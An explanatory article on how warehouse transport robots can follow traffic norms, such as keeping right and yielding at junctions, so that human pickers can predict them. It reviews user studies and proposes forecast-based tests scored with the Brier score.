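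In the researchers' model, an important rule protects group members only if enough bystanders are willing to punish violations, and members don't know how many are. Each encounter governed by a silly rule lets them learn whether one more bystander would punish violations, with nothing at stake. The simulated groups had 100 members, 60 of them punishers, and members benefited from belonging as long as more than half the group were punishers.

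When the researchers made members unsure of the share of punishers, about 75 per cent of the groups in which nine encounters in ten concerned silly rules were still together after 250 periods, with about 50 members left on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members. When the researchers cut the number of punishers to 40, the groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was the right response. But the rules had to be easy to enforce, and if members already knew how many punishers there were, silly rules were only a burden. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

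These simulations model enforcement among group members, so applying them to a robot's obedience is an extrapolation. Still, keeping right in an empty, well-lit aisle is close to a silly rule. It helps nobody at that moment, but pickers can see it from a distance many times a shift, and each time is modest evidence that the robots behave as the notice describes. A robot that takes the left lane whenever the aisle is empty saves a few seconds but doesn't give pickers this evidence.

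Seeing a robot keep right is evidence that it will yield at junctions only to the extent that the two norms depend on the same things. Keeping right depends on the route planner, while yielding depends on the junction sensor, the message it sends and the brakes. A robot that has lost contact with the sensor will keep right as usual, so pickers may trust it to yield at the junction. While the sensor is down, the site could switch on a warning lamp at every blind junction and have robots stop there.

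### One set of norms for the whole fleet

If pickers believe that all the robots share one set of norms, seeing five robots yield once each brings their belief to 0.86, the same as seeing one robot yield five times. If they think each robot has its own rules, their belief about each is only 0.32, because they have seen it yield only once. People therefore learn shared norms much faster, provided they know that the norms are shared.

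Pooling also means that one unexplained failure by any robot lowers the pickers' opinion of all of them. Suppose only some of the warehouse's 20 robots have the yielding norm, nobody can tell which, and pickers assume that either all have it or none do. With the earlier probabilities, if 13 robots have the norm, the yields outweigh the failures on average and pickers gradually come to believe in it. If only 12 have it, the failures outweigh the yields, and pickers eventually decide that no robot has the norm, although those 12 robots yield 95 per cent of the time.

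A site should therefore introduce a new norm on every robot at once. If some of the older machines can't follow it, they need an obvious mark, such as a different-coloured body, so that pickers can judge the two kinds separately.

### Showing the norm early

Some yields are much better evidence than others. If a picker steps right in front of a robot, almost any robot's safety system will stop it. If a robot without the norm would stop in 90 per cent of such encounters, five yields raise the picker's belief that the robot has the norm only from 0.20 to 0.25. A yield is stronger evidence when the robot reaches the junction well ahead of the picker and has time to cross, but waits. If a robot without the norm would do that one time in ten, one yield raises the belief from 0.20 to 0.70, and a second raises it to 0.96.

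Researchers have built software that chooses such revealing situations. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) models how people work out what a robot is optimising and selects the examples of the robot's behaviour that would teach them the most. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a robot takes a two-step detour round mud. Someone who compares this with the direct route can infer that the robot's objective penalises mud. The software then picks the next demonstration based on what the person probably now believes.

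The warehouse can do this without software. On a new picker's first morning, a supervisor can have two robots, one loaded and one empty, each reach a junction early and wait. Staging anything the robots don't do on an ordinary shift would be a mistake, because the next time a robot failed to do it, the picker would stop trusting the demonstration too.

Early encounters also matter because they affect what the picker sees later. A picker who decides that robots don't yield may wait more than 5 metres from the junction, where the sensor doesn't count them as approaching. The robot then correctly goes first, and the picker takes this as proof that robots don't yield.

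### Updates that nobody mentions

The better a robot has behaved, the longer people take to notice that its norms have changed. Suppose a picker has seen a robot yield 20 times in a row and is practically certain that yielding is one of its norms. An update then removes the norm, and the robot yields only half the time. If the picker assumes that norms never change, they need about 14 more encounters before they think the norm is more likely absent than present. The robot fails to yield in seven of those encounters, and each time the picker may have stepped out expecting it to wait.

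Real people would probably become suspicious sooner than that, but they would still have to find out by being wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes the same hazard in AI systems that give advice. After a year with such a system, a doctor may have learned that its advice about elderly patients is reliable, and an update that ignores this can make it dangerous to rely on that knowledge. The researchers propose training updated systems to stay compatible with what users have learned, and letting developers weigh compatibility against performance.

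Engineers testing new software for the warehouse robot should count it against the update if the robot no longer yields in any encounter where it used to, even if deliveries get faster. If the site goes ahead with the update, a visible change on the robots, such as a new colour for the yielding light, would warn pickers not to rely on what they had learned, as long as the briefing explains the change.

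### When robots change people's own norms

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether people would become less sure that a group's rules hold if many machines ignored its silly ones.

People don't seem to copy robots in the way they copy one another. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (2021) found the evidence that people conform to robots for purely social reasons "still inconclusive". The influence of other people is easier to show. In *If you Cheat, I Cheat*, Ayub, Hu and colleagues (2021) had 78 students sort cards with a slow, error-prone Baxter robot for what they thought was course credit. Students who had just watched an actor cheat at the task were more likely to cheat themselves, but leaving a list of the rules on the table made no significant difference. All the students had already heard the rules, and a study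 of this size could have missed a modest effect. Still, the study suggests that a new picker who sees colleagues block robots for fun will learn more from that than from a notice listing the rules.

A robot that talks may weaken a norm by accident. Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, showed 58 people a video in which a person told a Pepper robot either to inspect a computer or to knock one over. In both versions, the robot asked whether it should do this to the computer on the left or the one on the right. People who saw the robot ask which computer to knock over then rated doing so as more permissible, both in their own view and in what they thought was the robot's. Compared with the other group, the increase was about one standard deviation, which is large. In an earlier text-only version with 47 people, Williams, Jackson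 and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, found that people's own ratings of how permissible it was to destroy a computer rose from 2.4 to 3.8 out of 7.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the person's request, rather than the robot's question, may have caused the change, and neither study looked at what people did afterwards. The remedy is simple enough to be worth adopting anyway. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams have the robot check every possible meaning of a command against its norms before it asks which one the speaker intended. If a supervisor tells the transport robot to wait in the aisle mouth, it should reply that it doesn't wait in aisle mouths rather than ask which one the supervisor means.

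The strongest evidence comes from driving. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people drove small robotic cars in pairs over the internet. Each pair met head-on on a single road ten times. When people steered for themselves and couldn't exchange messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6 per cent of rounds. This fell to 4.7 per cent when the cars swerved automatically at the last moment. With automatic braking, which left the decision to the driver, it was 48.6 per cent.

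Automatic steering changed the incentives. Two drivers who both kept going without it would crash and earn nothing, so each had a reason to give way if the other didn't. With automatic steering, a driver who kept going never did worse than one who gave way. Drivers with automatic steering arrived 2.5 seconds sooner on average. But when the researchers switched it off halfway through for 15 of the pairs, those drivers did not give way significantly more often in the remaining five rounds. In a follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), automatic steering again made people more self-interested, and this outweighed the extra cooperation that a more realistic setting encouraged.

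The automation in these experiments was in people's own cars, and the other driver was a person. A warehouse robot that always yields is similar in that pickers no longer have any reason to slow down for it. Nobody has shown that they would stop slowing down for each other too, but it could be dangerous if they did, because a colleague pushing a loaded trolley has no scanner and can't stop as quickly as a robot. The site can check by counting how often pickers give way to one another at blind junctions before the robots arrive and again a few months later.

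## Testing whether norms make the robot easier to predict

Even if a site writes sensible norms, programs them correctly and explains them to everyone, its pickers may still not know what the robots will do next. Most experiments on norm-following robots can't show whether people can predict the robot, because they measure whether people liked it or felt safe near it. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) came closer by measuring how early a person and a robot agreed on which way to pass each other.

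### Five controllers in a hallway

In the first of their two studies, 45 people played factory inspectors in a mock hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. They walked from end to end putting stickers on boards, while a wheeled robot travelled the other way and met them head-on each time. Everyone did this with five controllers, in varying order:

- The baseline controller avoided collisions but did nothing to signal its intentions.
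- The destination controller moved so as to make clear which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- The fixed-side controller picked left or right at random beforehand and made that side clear.
- The adaptive controller predicted which side the person would take and signalled the other one.
- The momentum controller worked out from both parties' movements which way they were starting to pass, and exaggerated its own part.

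The researchers repeatedly calculated how close the robot and the person would come to each other if both kept their current speed and direction. They counted the conflict as resolved once this predicted centre-to-centre distance rose above 0.8 metres and stayed there. The resolution time is the time between that moment and the moment the two were actually closest, so a longer time is better.

| Controller | Resolution time | Robot's share of the avoiding | Competence (out of 9) | Discomfort (out of 9) |
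|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Baseline | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

Participants walked at about 1.1 metres per second and the robot moved at no more than 0.33, so the gap between them shrank by about 1.4 metres every second. They had settled the encounter by the time they were about 2.3 metres apart with the momentum controller, compared with about 40 centimetres with the baseline.

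The destination controller did badly because one end of a hallway lies straight ahead and the other straight behind. Driving down the middle makes the robot's destination obvious, but the participants already knew the destination and needed to know which side to walk on.

Participants rated the two controllers that responded to the person as significantly more competent than the other three. The fixed-side controller resolved encounters about as early as the adaptive one, but participants rated it no more competent than the baseline. One participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style".

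The researchers also asked whether people could tell quickly and accurately where the robot was going, and found no significant differences between controllers. This may be because people can easily tell where any of the robots is going in a hallway with two ends. Asking which side the robot would pass on might have revealed a difference.

Goyal and colleagues calculated the resolution times only after getting this null result, so the times are exploratory evidence, although the ranking held for any threshold between 0.6 and 1 metre. The times also measure prediction only indirectly, because a robot that swerves early increases the predicted distance by itself, even if the person hasn't noticed. But people did at least three quarters of the avoiding with every controller, so they were probably committing to a side earlier too.

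### Ending up on the customary side is not enough

Across all five controllers, 69 per cent of encounters ended with the two passing on the same side, far more than chance. The participants evidently had a convention, but following it didn't make the encounters go better. The baseline and destination controllers left the choice of side to the person, and 76 and 81 per cent of their encounters ended on the customary side. People and robot also resolved these encounters latest.

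With the fixed-side controller, only 51 per cent of encounters ended on the customary side, about what one would expect if people went along with whichever side the robot picked. They did so about a second sooner than with the baseline, even though the robot's choice went against their habit half the time.

In the warehouse, a robot that drives down the middle of the aisle and moves over at the last moment may pass nearly everyone on the right and still leave them unsure which way it will go. If the robot is already in the right-hand lane when a picker first sees it, the picker has the whole approach to adjust. The passing rule should therefore include a deadline for moving over, as the warehouse's does, and the site should test whether the robot meets it.

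The study didn't test a keep-right norm, so its results don't show that one would be useless. No controller had a rule of taking the customary side, and nobody told the participants which side the robot would take, so they couldn't have used such a rule to predict its movements. The researchers also didn't vary signalling and norm-following independently. The adaptive controllers, for example, both signalled a side and accommodated the person's preference, so the results can't separate their effects. Finally, the researchers averaged the measurements within each trial, which hides any learning from one encounter to the next.

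The hallway was also straight, so participants could watch the robot approach, which gives signals their best chance and norms their worst.

### Walkers with their minds elsewhere

In the second study, Goyal and colleagues used three of the controllers. Another 45 people did the same job while listening to a recorded passage through earbuds and answering questions about it on a phone. The resolution times were 2.35 seconds with the momentum controller, 1.78 with the adaptive one and 0.81 with the baseline. People also changed speed less abruptly when the robot used the momentum controller than when it used the baseline.

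Their questionnaire ratings of the three controllers did not differ significantly. Anyone relying on those ratings alone would have concluded that the choice of controller didn't matter.

All three times are longer than in the first study, but this doesn't mean that distraction helps, because the distracted participants were different people and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. The researchers expected clear signals to matter more to distracted people than to attentive ones, but found no evidence of that.

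A bigger doubt is the robot's speed. Goyal and colleagues suspect that a robot moving at 0.33 metres per second let people concentrate on the recording without worrying about a collision. The warehouse robot can travel nearly four times as fast. *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) used faster speeds, 1.4 and 2.8 metres per second, so that people's responses would be "informative rather than trivial". A site should test its robots at their working speed, once it has checked that this is safe.

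### Studies that seem to disagree

A 2025 experiment appears to contradict the hallway results. In *Overlapping Social Navigation Principles*, Ikeda, Higger and colleagues showed 166 people online videos of the four-legged robot Spot coming round a corner and passing someone in a hallway 1.5 metres wide. In one video, Spot kept right, walked at 0.5 metres per second and pointed its arm where it was going. The other three videos were the same except that Spot walked down the middle in one, sped up to 1.3 metres per second in another, and didn't point in the third.

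Viewers ranked the complete version best and the one that didn't keep right worst. They expected to feel less safe near the robot in the middle than near the fast one. Not keeping right also lowered their ratings of how clear and predictable the robot's path was, but leaving out the gesture lowered them more.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Before the test, the viewers watched a video of people walking on the right of a hallway, which more or less taught them the norm. The robot that broke the norm also moved down the middle of a narrow hallway, not down the left, so viewers may have objected mainly to its being in the way. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' study made the same complaint about the baseline and destination controllers. Isolating the effect of the norm would require comparing a robot that always keeps right with one that always keeps left.

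The main experiment in *Look Further* comes closer to separating a custom from a signal, though that was not its purpose. The 42 participants worked for the robot's developer in Japan, where people keep left. A delivery robot that moved from the middle of the hallway to the left when it was 8 metres away scored higher for safety and smoothness than three alternatives. The alternatives were already on the left and stayed there, then carried on, slowed down or stopped as the person approached. All four robots followed the custom, so it can't explain the difference in scores. Some participants said they felt reassured when they could see that the robot had noticed them. The highest-scoring robot also passed 20 centimetres closer to the wall, and people may have liked the extra room.

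At blind corners, none of the robots did clearly better than the others, and many participants barely noticed a difference. The favourite robot also didn't get people to their destination faster in either setting. The questionnaire included a question about whether the robot was unpredictable, but the published smoothness score averages the answer with four others.

*Can I Just Pass by?* (Bergman, Bedaf and colleagues, 2020) describes an older experiment that measured predictability directly. Thirty people in the Netherlands walked towards a mock-up of a factory transport robot, which a researcher was secretly steering. For half of them, the robot drove straight ahead and stopped in front of them. For the others, it curved to its right and went past. The curving robot scored 4.1 out of 5 for legibility, and the stopping robot scored 3.1. For predictability, the curving robot scored only 2.7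 and the stopping robot 2.4, which was not a significant difference.

This fits the definitions of the two terms. The participants met the robot only once, and nobody had told them how it would move, so they could interpret its swerve but had no reason to expect it. Several said they had looked for some kind of contact with the robot, as they would with a person, and found none. The groups were small, and the two robots differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show how much keeping right contributed.

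Broader reviews add little. Lawrence (2023), in *The Unspoken Rules of Engagement*, reviewed 69 user studies and found that people generally prefer robots that follow social norms. The results for navigation were more mixed, and in two studies following the norms didn't reliably make a robot seem more socially intelligent. Lawrence also ran an experiment in which people trusted a robot less and felt more uncomfortable when it broke norms during a scavenger hunt, such as by stealing the participant's object and damaging boxes marked "fragile". We can learn little from this expected result about a robot that drives on the wrong side of an aisle.

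*Toward understanding the effects of socially aware robot behavior* (2023) notes that experiments on norm-following had covered only specific scenarios. It surveys researchers about what they think happens in general, but their opinions can't replace a test on the people who meet the robot. *Would You Mind Me if I Pass by You?* did put 23 people in a narrow corridor with a real robot, but it measured how warm the robot seemed and which version people preferred, not how well they could predict it. They preferred the version that turned its body to make room.

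In these experiments, the researchers never told people a robot's norm and then asked them to predict its next move, but a site can run that test itself.

### Separating the norm from the signal

The test needs a spare aisle, a robot and a few dozen staff. It independently varies when the robot moves to its side of the aisle (early, at say 8 metres from the picker, or late, at 3 metres) and whether the robot follows a norm that the picker has heard.

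| What the site tells the picker | Robot moves over early | Robot moves over late |
|---|---|---|
| "Robots keep right", and this one always does | Norm and signal | Norm only |
| "Robots may use either side", and this one picks at random | Signal only | Neither |

The fixed-side controller in the hallway study roughly fits the "signal only" cell. Its success suggests the norm may add little in a straight aisle where the robot moves over early. The norm should be most useful when the robot moves over late or comes round a corner.

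Each picker can meet both the early and the late robot, but should hear only one of the two statements, because people can't deliberately forget a norm they have heard. If there are enough staff, a third group should hear nothing and meet a robot that always keeps right. Comparing this group with the first would show how much the statement adds to what people can learn by watching.

The next step is to pause a video of the robot and ask people what it will do. Researchers have long tested legibility by showing people the first part of a recorded movement and asking them to predict the goal. A site can adapt this by filming encounters from a picker's eye level and pausing the video just before the robot comes into view, as it appears, and one second later. At each pause, the picker estimates the probability, from 0 to 100 per cent, that the robot will pass on a given side. For clips of junctions,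 the site can ask whether the robot will wait.

The first pause matters most because the pickers have nothing to see yet. A picker who has heard "robots may use either side" can only guess, while one who knows and believes the norm should already be nearly certain. If the two groups do equally well then, the briefing has failed. The "signal only" group should have caught up by the third pause, and the distance the robot has travelled by then shows how much warning the norm gave.

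Video is better than stopping a real robot mid-approach, because the stop itself would look like yielding. But Goyal and colleagues object that watching a recording leaves out the essential interaction, in which people in a hallway also act and the robot responds. The same pickers should therefore also walk past the real robot, so that the site can compare their forecasts with what they do.

### Scoring the forecasts

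Counting right and wrong answers would treat a picker who is 51 per cent sure the same as one who is 99 per cent sure. Squared error, also known as the Brier score, takes the difference into account:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the robot takes the action being predicted and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose the robot yields 19 times in 20. If a picker always predicts a 0.9 chance that the robot will yield, the picker scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 when it yields and 0.9² = 0.81 when it doesn't. The picker's average score is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.81 = 0.05.

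| Constant forecast that the robot will yield | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 |

A picker who can't predict the robot and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever the robot does. A confident forecast that turns out wrong scores much worse. A picker who gives the same forecast every time scores best with the true frequency, 0.95, so pickers have no reason to exaggerate or hedge.

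Somebody who has noticed only that the robot nearly always yields will get a good score, 0.0475, without understanding when it won't, so the clips need to include the exceptions. In the earlier example, robots were already crossing in 30 per cent of encounters and yielded in 95 per cent of the rest, or 66.5 per cent of all encounters. A picker who knows only the overall figure scores about 0.22, hardly better than guessing, while one who knows the exception and can see when it applies scores about 0.03.

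If the site films more exceptions than pickers normally meet, it should score the exceptions separately. Otherwise the average would give them more weight than they have in the pickers' normal work.

One picker's score doesn't mean much because it depends heavily on chance. If a picker makes 20 forecasts of 0.9, there is a 36 per cent chance that the robot yields every time, which gives a score of 0.01. If the robot fails to yield twice, the same picker with the same knowledge scores 0.09. The site should pool scores from many pickers and show them different clips, because one odd encounter that everybody watches would distort all their scores at once.

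The forecasts also help to locate a fault. If pickers who know the norm forecast a 95 per cent chance that the robot will yield, but it yields only 70 per cent of the time, the engineers need to fix the robot. If it yields 95 per cent of the time but pickers forecast 60 per cent, the briefing or the notice needs improving.

### Measuring what people do, shift after shift

An overhead camera can measure the resolution time in the live encounters. The site should set its own distance threshold, since a picker with a trolley takes up more room than a student with a sheet of stickers. Other useful measures are how long each picker takes compared with walking the same aisle alone, how often they stop or change sides, and how often the robot makes a protective stop.

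Comfort ratings are a poor substitute for these measurements, particularly over time. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), 32 people repeatedly passed a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide, and their comfort ratings did not rise from one encounter to the next. In the bottleneck experiment with a robot that backed up, people lost much less time by their third encounter. The two studies used different robots and tasks, but they suggest that people can learn to deal with a robot without reporting more comfort around it.

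Newcomers need a separate test, because the workforce average could be high even if every agency worker is guessing. They can predict what the robots will do before the briefing, just after it and at the end of their first shift. If their scores improve only at the end of the shift, they have learned from the robots rather than the briefing. That may be acceptable in an aisle, but it is a risky way to learn about blind junctions.

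The tests should also cover distracted workers. Many warehouse jobs involve listening to instructions or reading a screen, so some live encounters with the robot should happen while the picker is doing one of these. Asking pickers to predict what the robot will do is less useful here, because the question draws their attention to it, so the site should rely on how they act instead.

A site should repeat the whole test after a week, after a month, and whenever an update changes how the robots behave. It should use new clips each time so that people can't answer from memory. It should also take measurements before introducing the norm, as a baseline for the later results.

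### When people take advantage of a yielding robot

Pickers who no longer need to slow down for a robot may start to push in front of it, and a robot that yields to everybody could then spend much of the shift waiting.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible remedy with 27 people, who each crossed the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. The vehicle didn't always give way. When it and the pedestrian were on course to collide, it chose between full and half speed twice a second, with probabilities from a game-theoretic model. In this model, each side becomes more likely to yield as the gap closes but is never certain to.

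The pedestrians won 57 per cent of the contested moments. The experimenter started the vehicle closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the results towards an even split, so this figure doesn't show how people would normally treat such a vehicle. The vehicle also moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and pedestrians had to put one foot on each floor tile to slow them down to match. The pedestrians' behaviour best fitted a model in which a collision or near miss was only as bad as a 3-second delay.

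The person riding in the vehicle had to make three emergency stops. All the pedestrians involved said they had been deliberately testing that person and wouldn't have been so aggressive without the safeguard. Three incidents are not many, and Soni and Fox didn't include a vehicle that always yields for comparison. Still, some people evidently act more aggressively when they are sure that something will stop for them.

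*Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) reports the reverse on the streets of Seoul, where people consistently had to give way to delivery robots that rarely moved aside for anyone. This is weaker evidence against exploitation than it seems, because people can't take advantage of courtesy that a robot rarely shows. It does show that people may end up doing all the avoiding, which site operators should also watch for.

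Having the robot occasionally not yield would work badly in the warehouse because it would make the notice untrue. If robots are losing too much time, the site can change the rule openly, for example by giving robots priority at one busy junction with good visibility and posting a sign there.

Before doing so, the site should check that the pickers are really to blame. Suppose people approach a junction independently at an average rate of r per second, and the robot may go once 5 seconds have passed without a new arrival. Its average wait in seconds is then:

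(e^(5r) − 1) / r − 5

With one person every 10 seconds, the wait is about 1.5 seconds. With one every 5 seconds, it is 3.6, and with one every 2.5 seconds, it is 11. Quadrupling the traffic makes the wait about seven times as long, even if nobody takes advantage of the robot. Exploitation is a better explanation when the waits are much longer than traffic alone would cause, or when pickers start stepping in front of robots that are already crossing.

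### Signs that a norm is failing

Some problems will show up on the warehouse floor before anybody runs another test:

- **Hesitation.** The robot and a picker stop for each other, and both wait. Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026), in *Walking with Robots*, filmed cleaning robots at a large European airport and describe how a robot's sudden halt can make people halt too, unsure whether to go or wait. If this still happens after a month, pickers either don't know the yielding norm or can't tell when the robot is following it.
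- **Detours.** Pickers take a longer route to avoid the robots. This can make the other measurements look better, because the people who find the robots hardest to deal with no longer meet them. The site should compare the routes pickers take with those they took before the robots arrived.
- **Pushing in.** Protective stops become more frequent at junctions where the robot's behaviour hasn't changed. The cause may be impatience, or pickers may believe that the robot will stop even when it is already crossing. Their forecasts for clips of that exception will help to distinguish the two.
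- **Ratings that improve while forecasts don't.** Pickers report feeling more comfortable, but their scores stay near 0.25. They have grown used to robots they still can't predict, and may now walk closer to them. The site should go back over the notice, the signals and the robots' logs before it treats the better ratings as good news.
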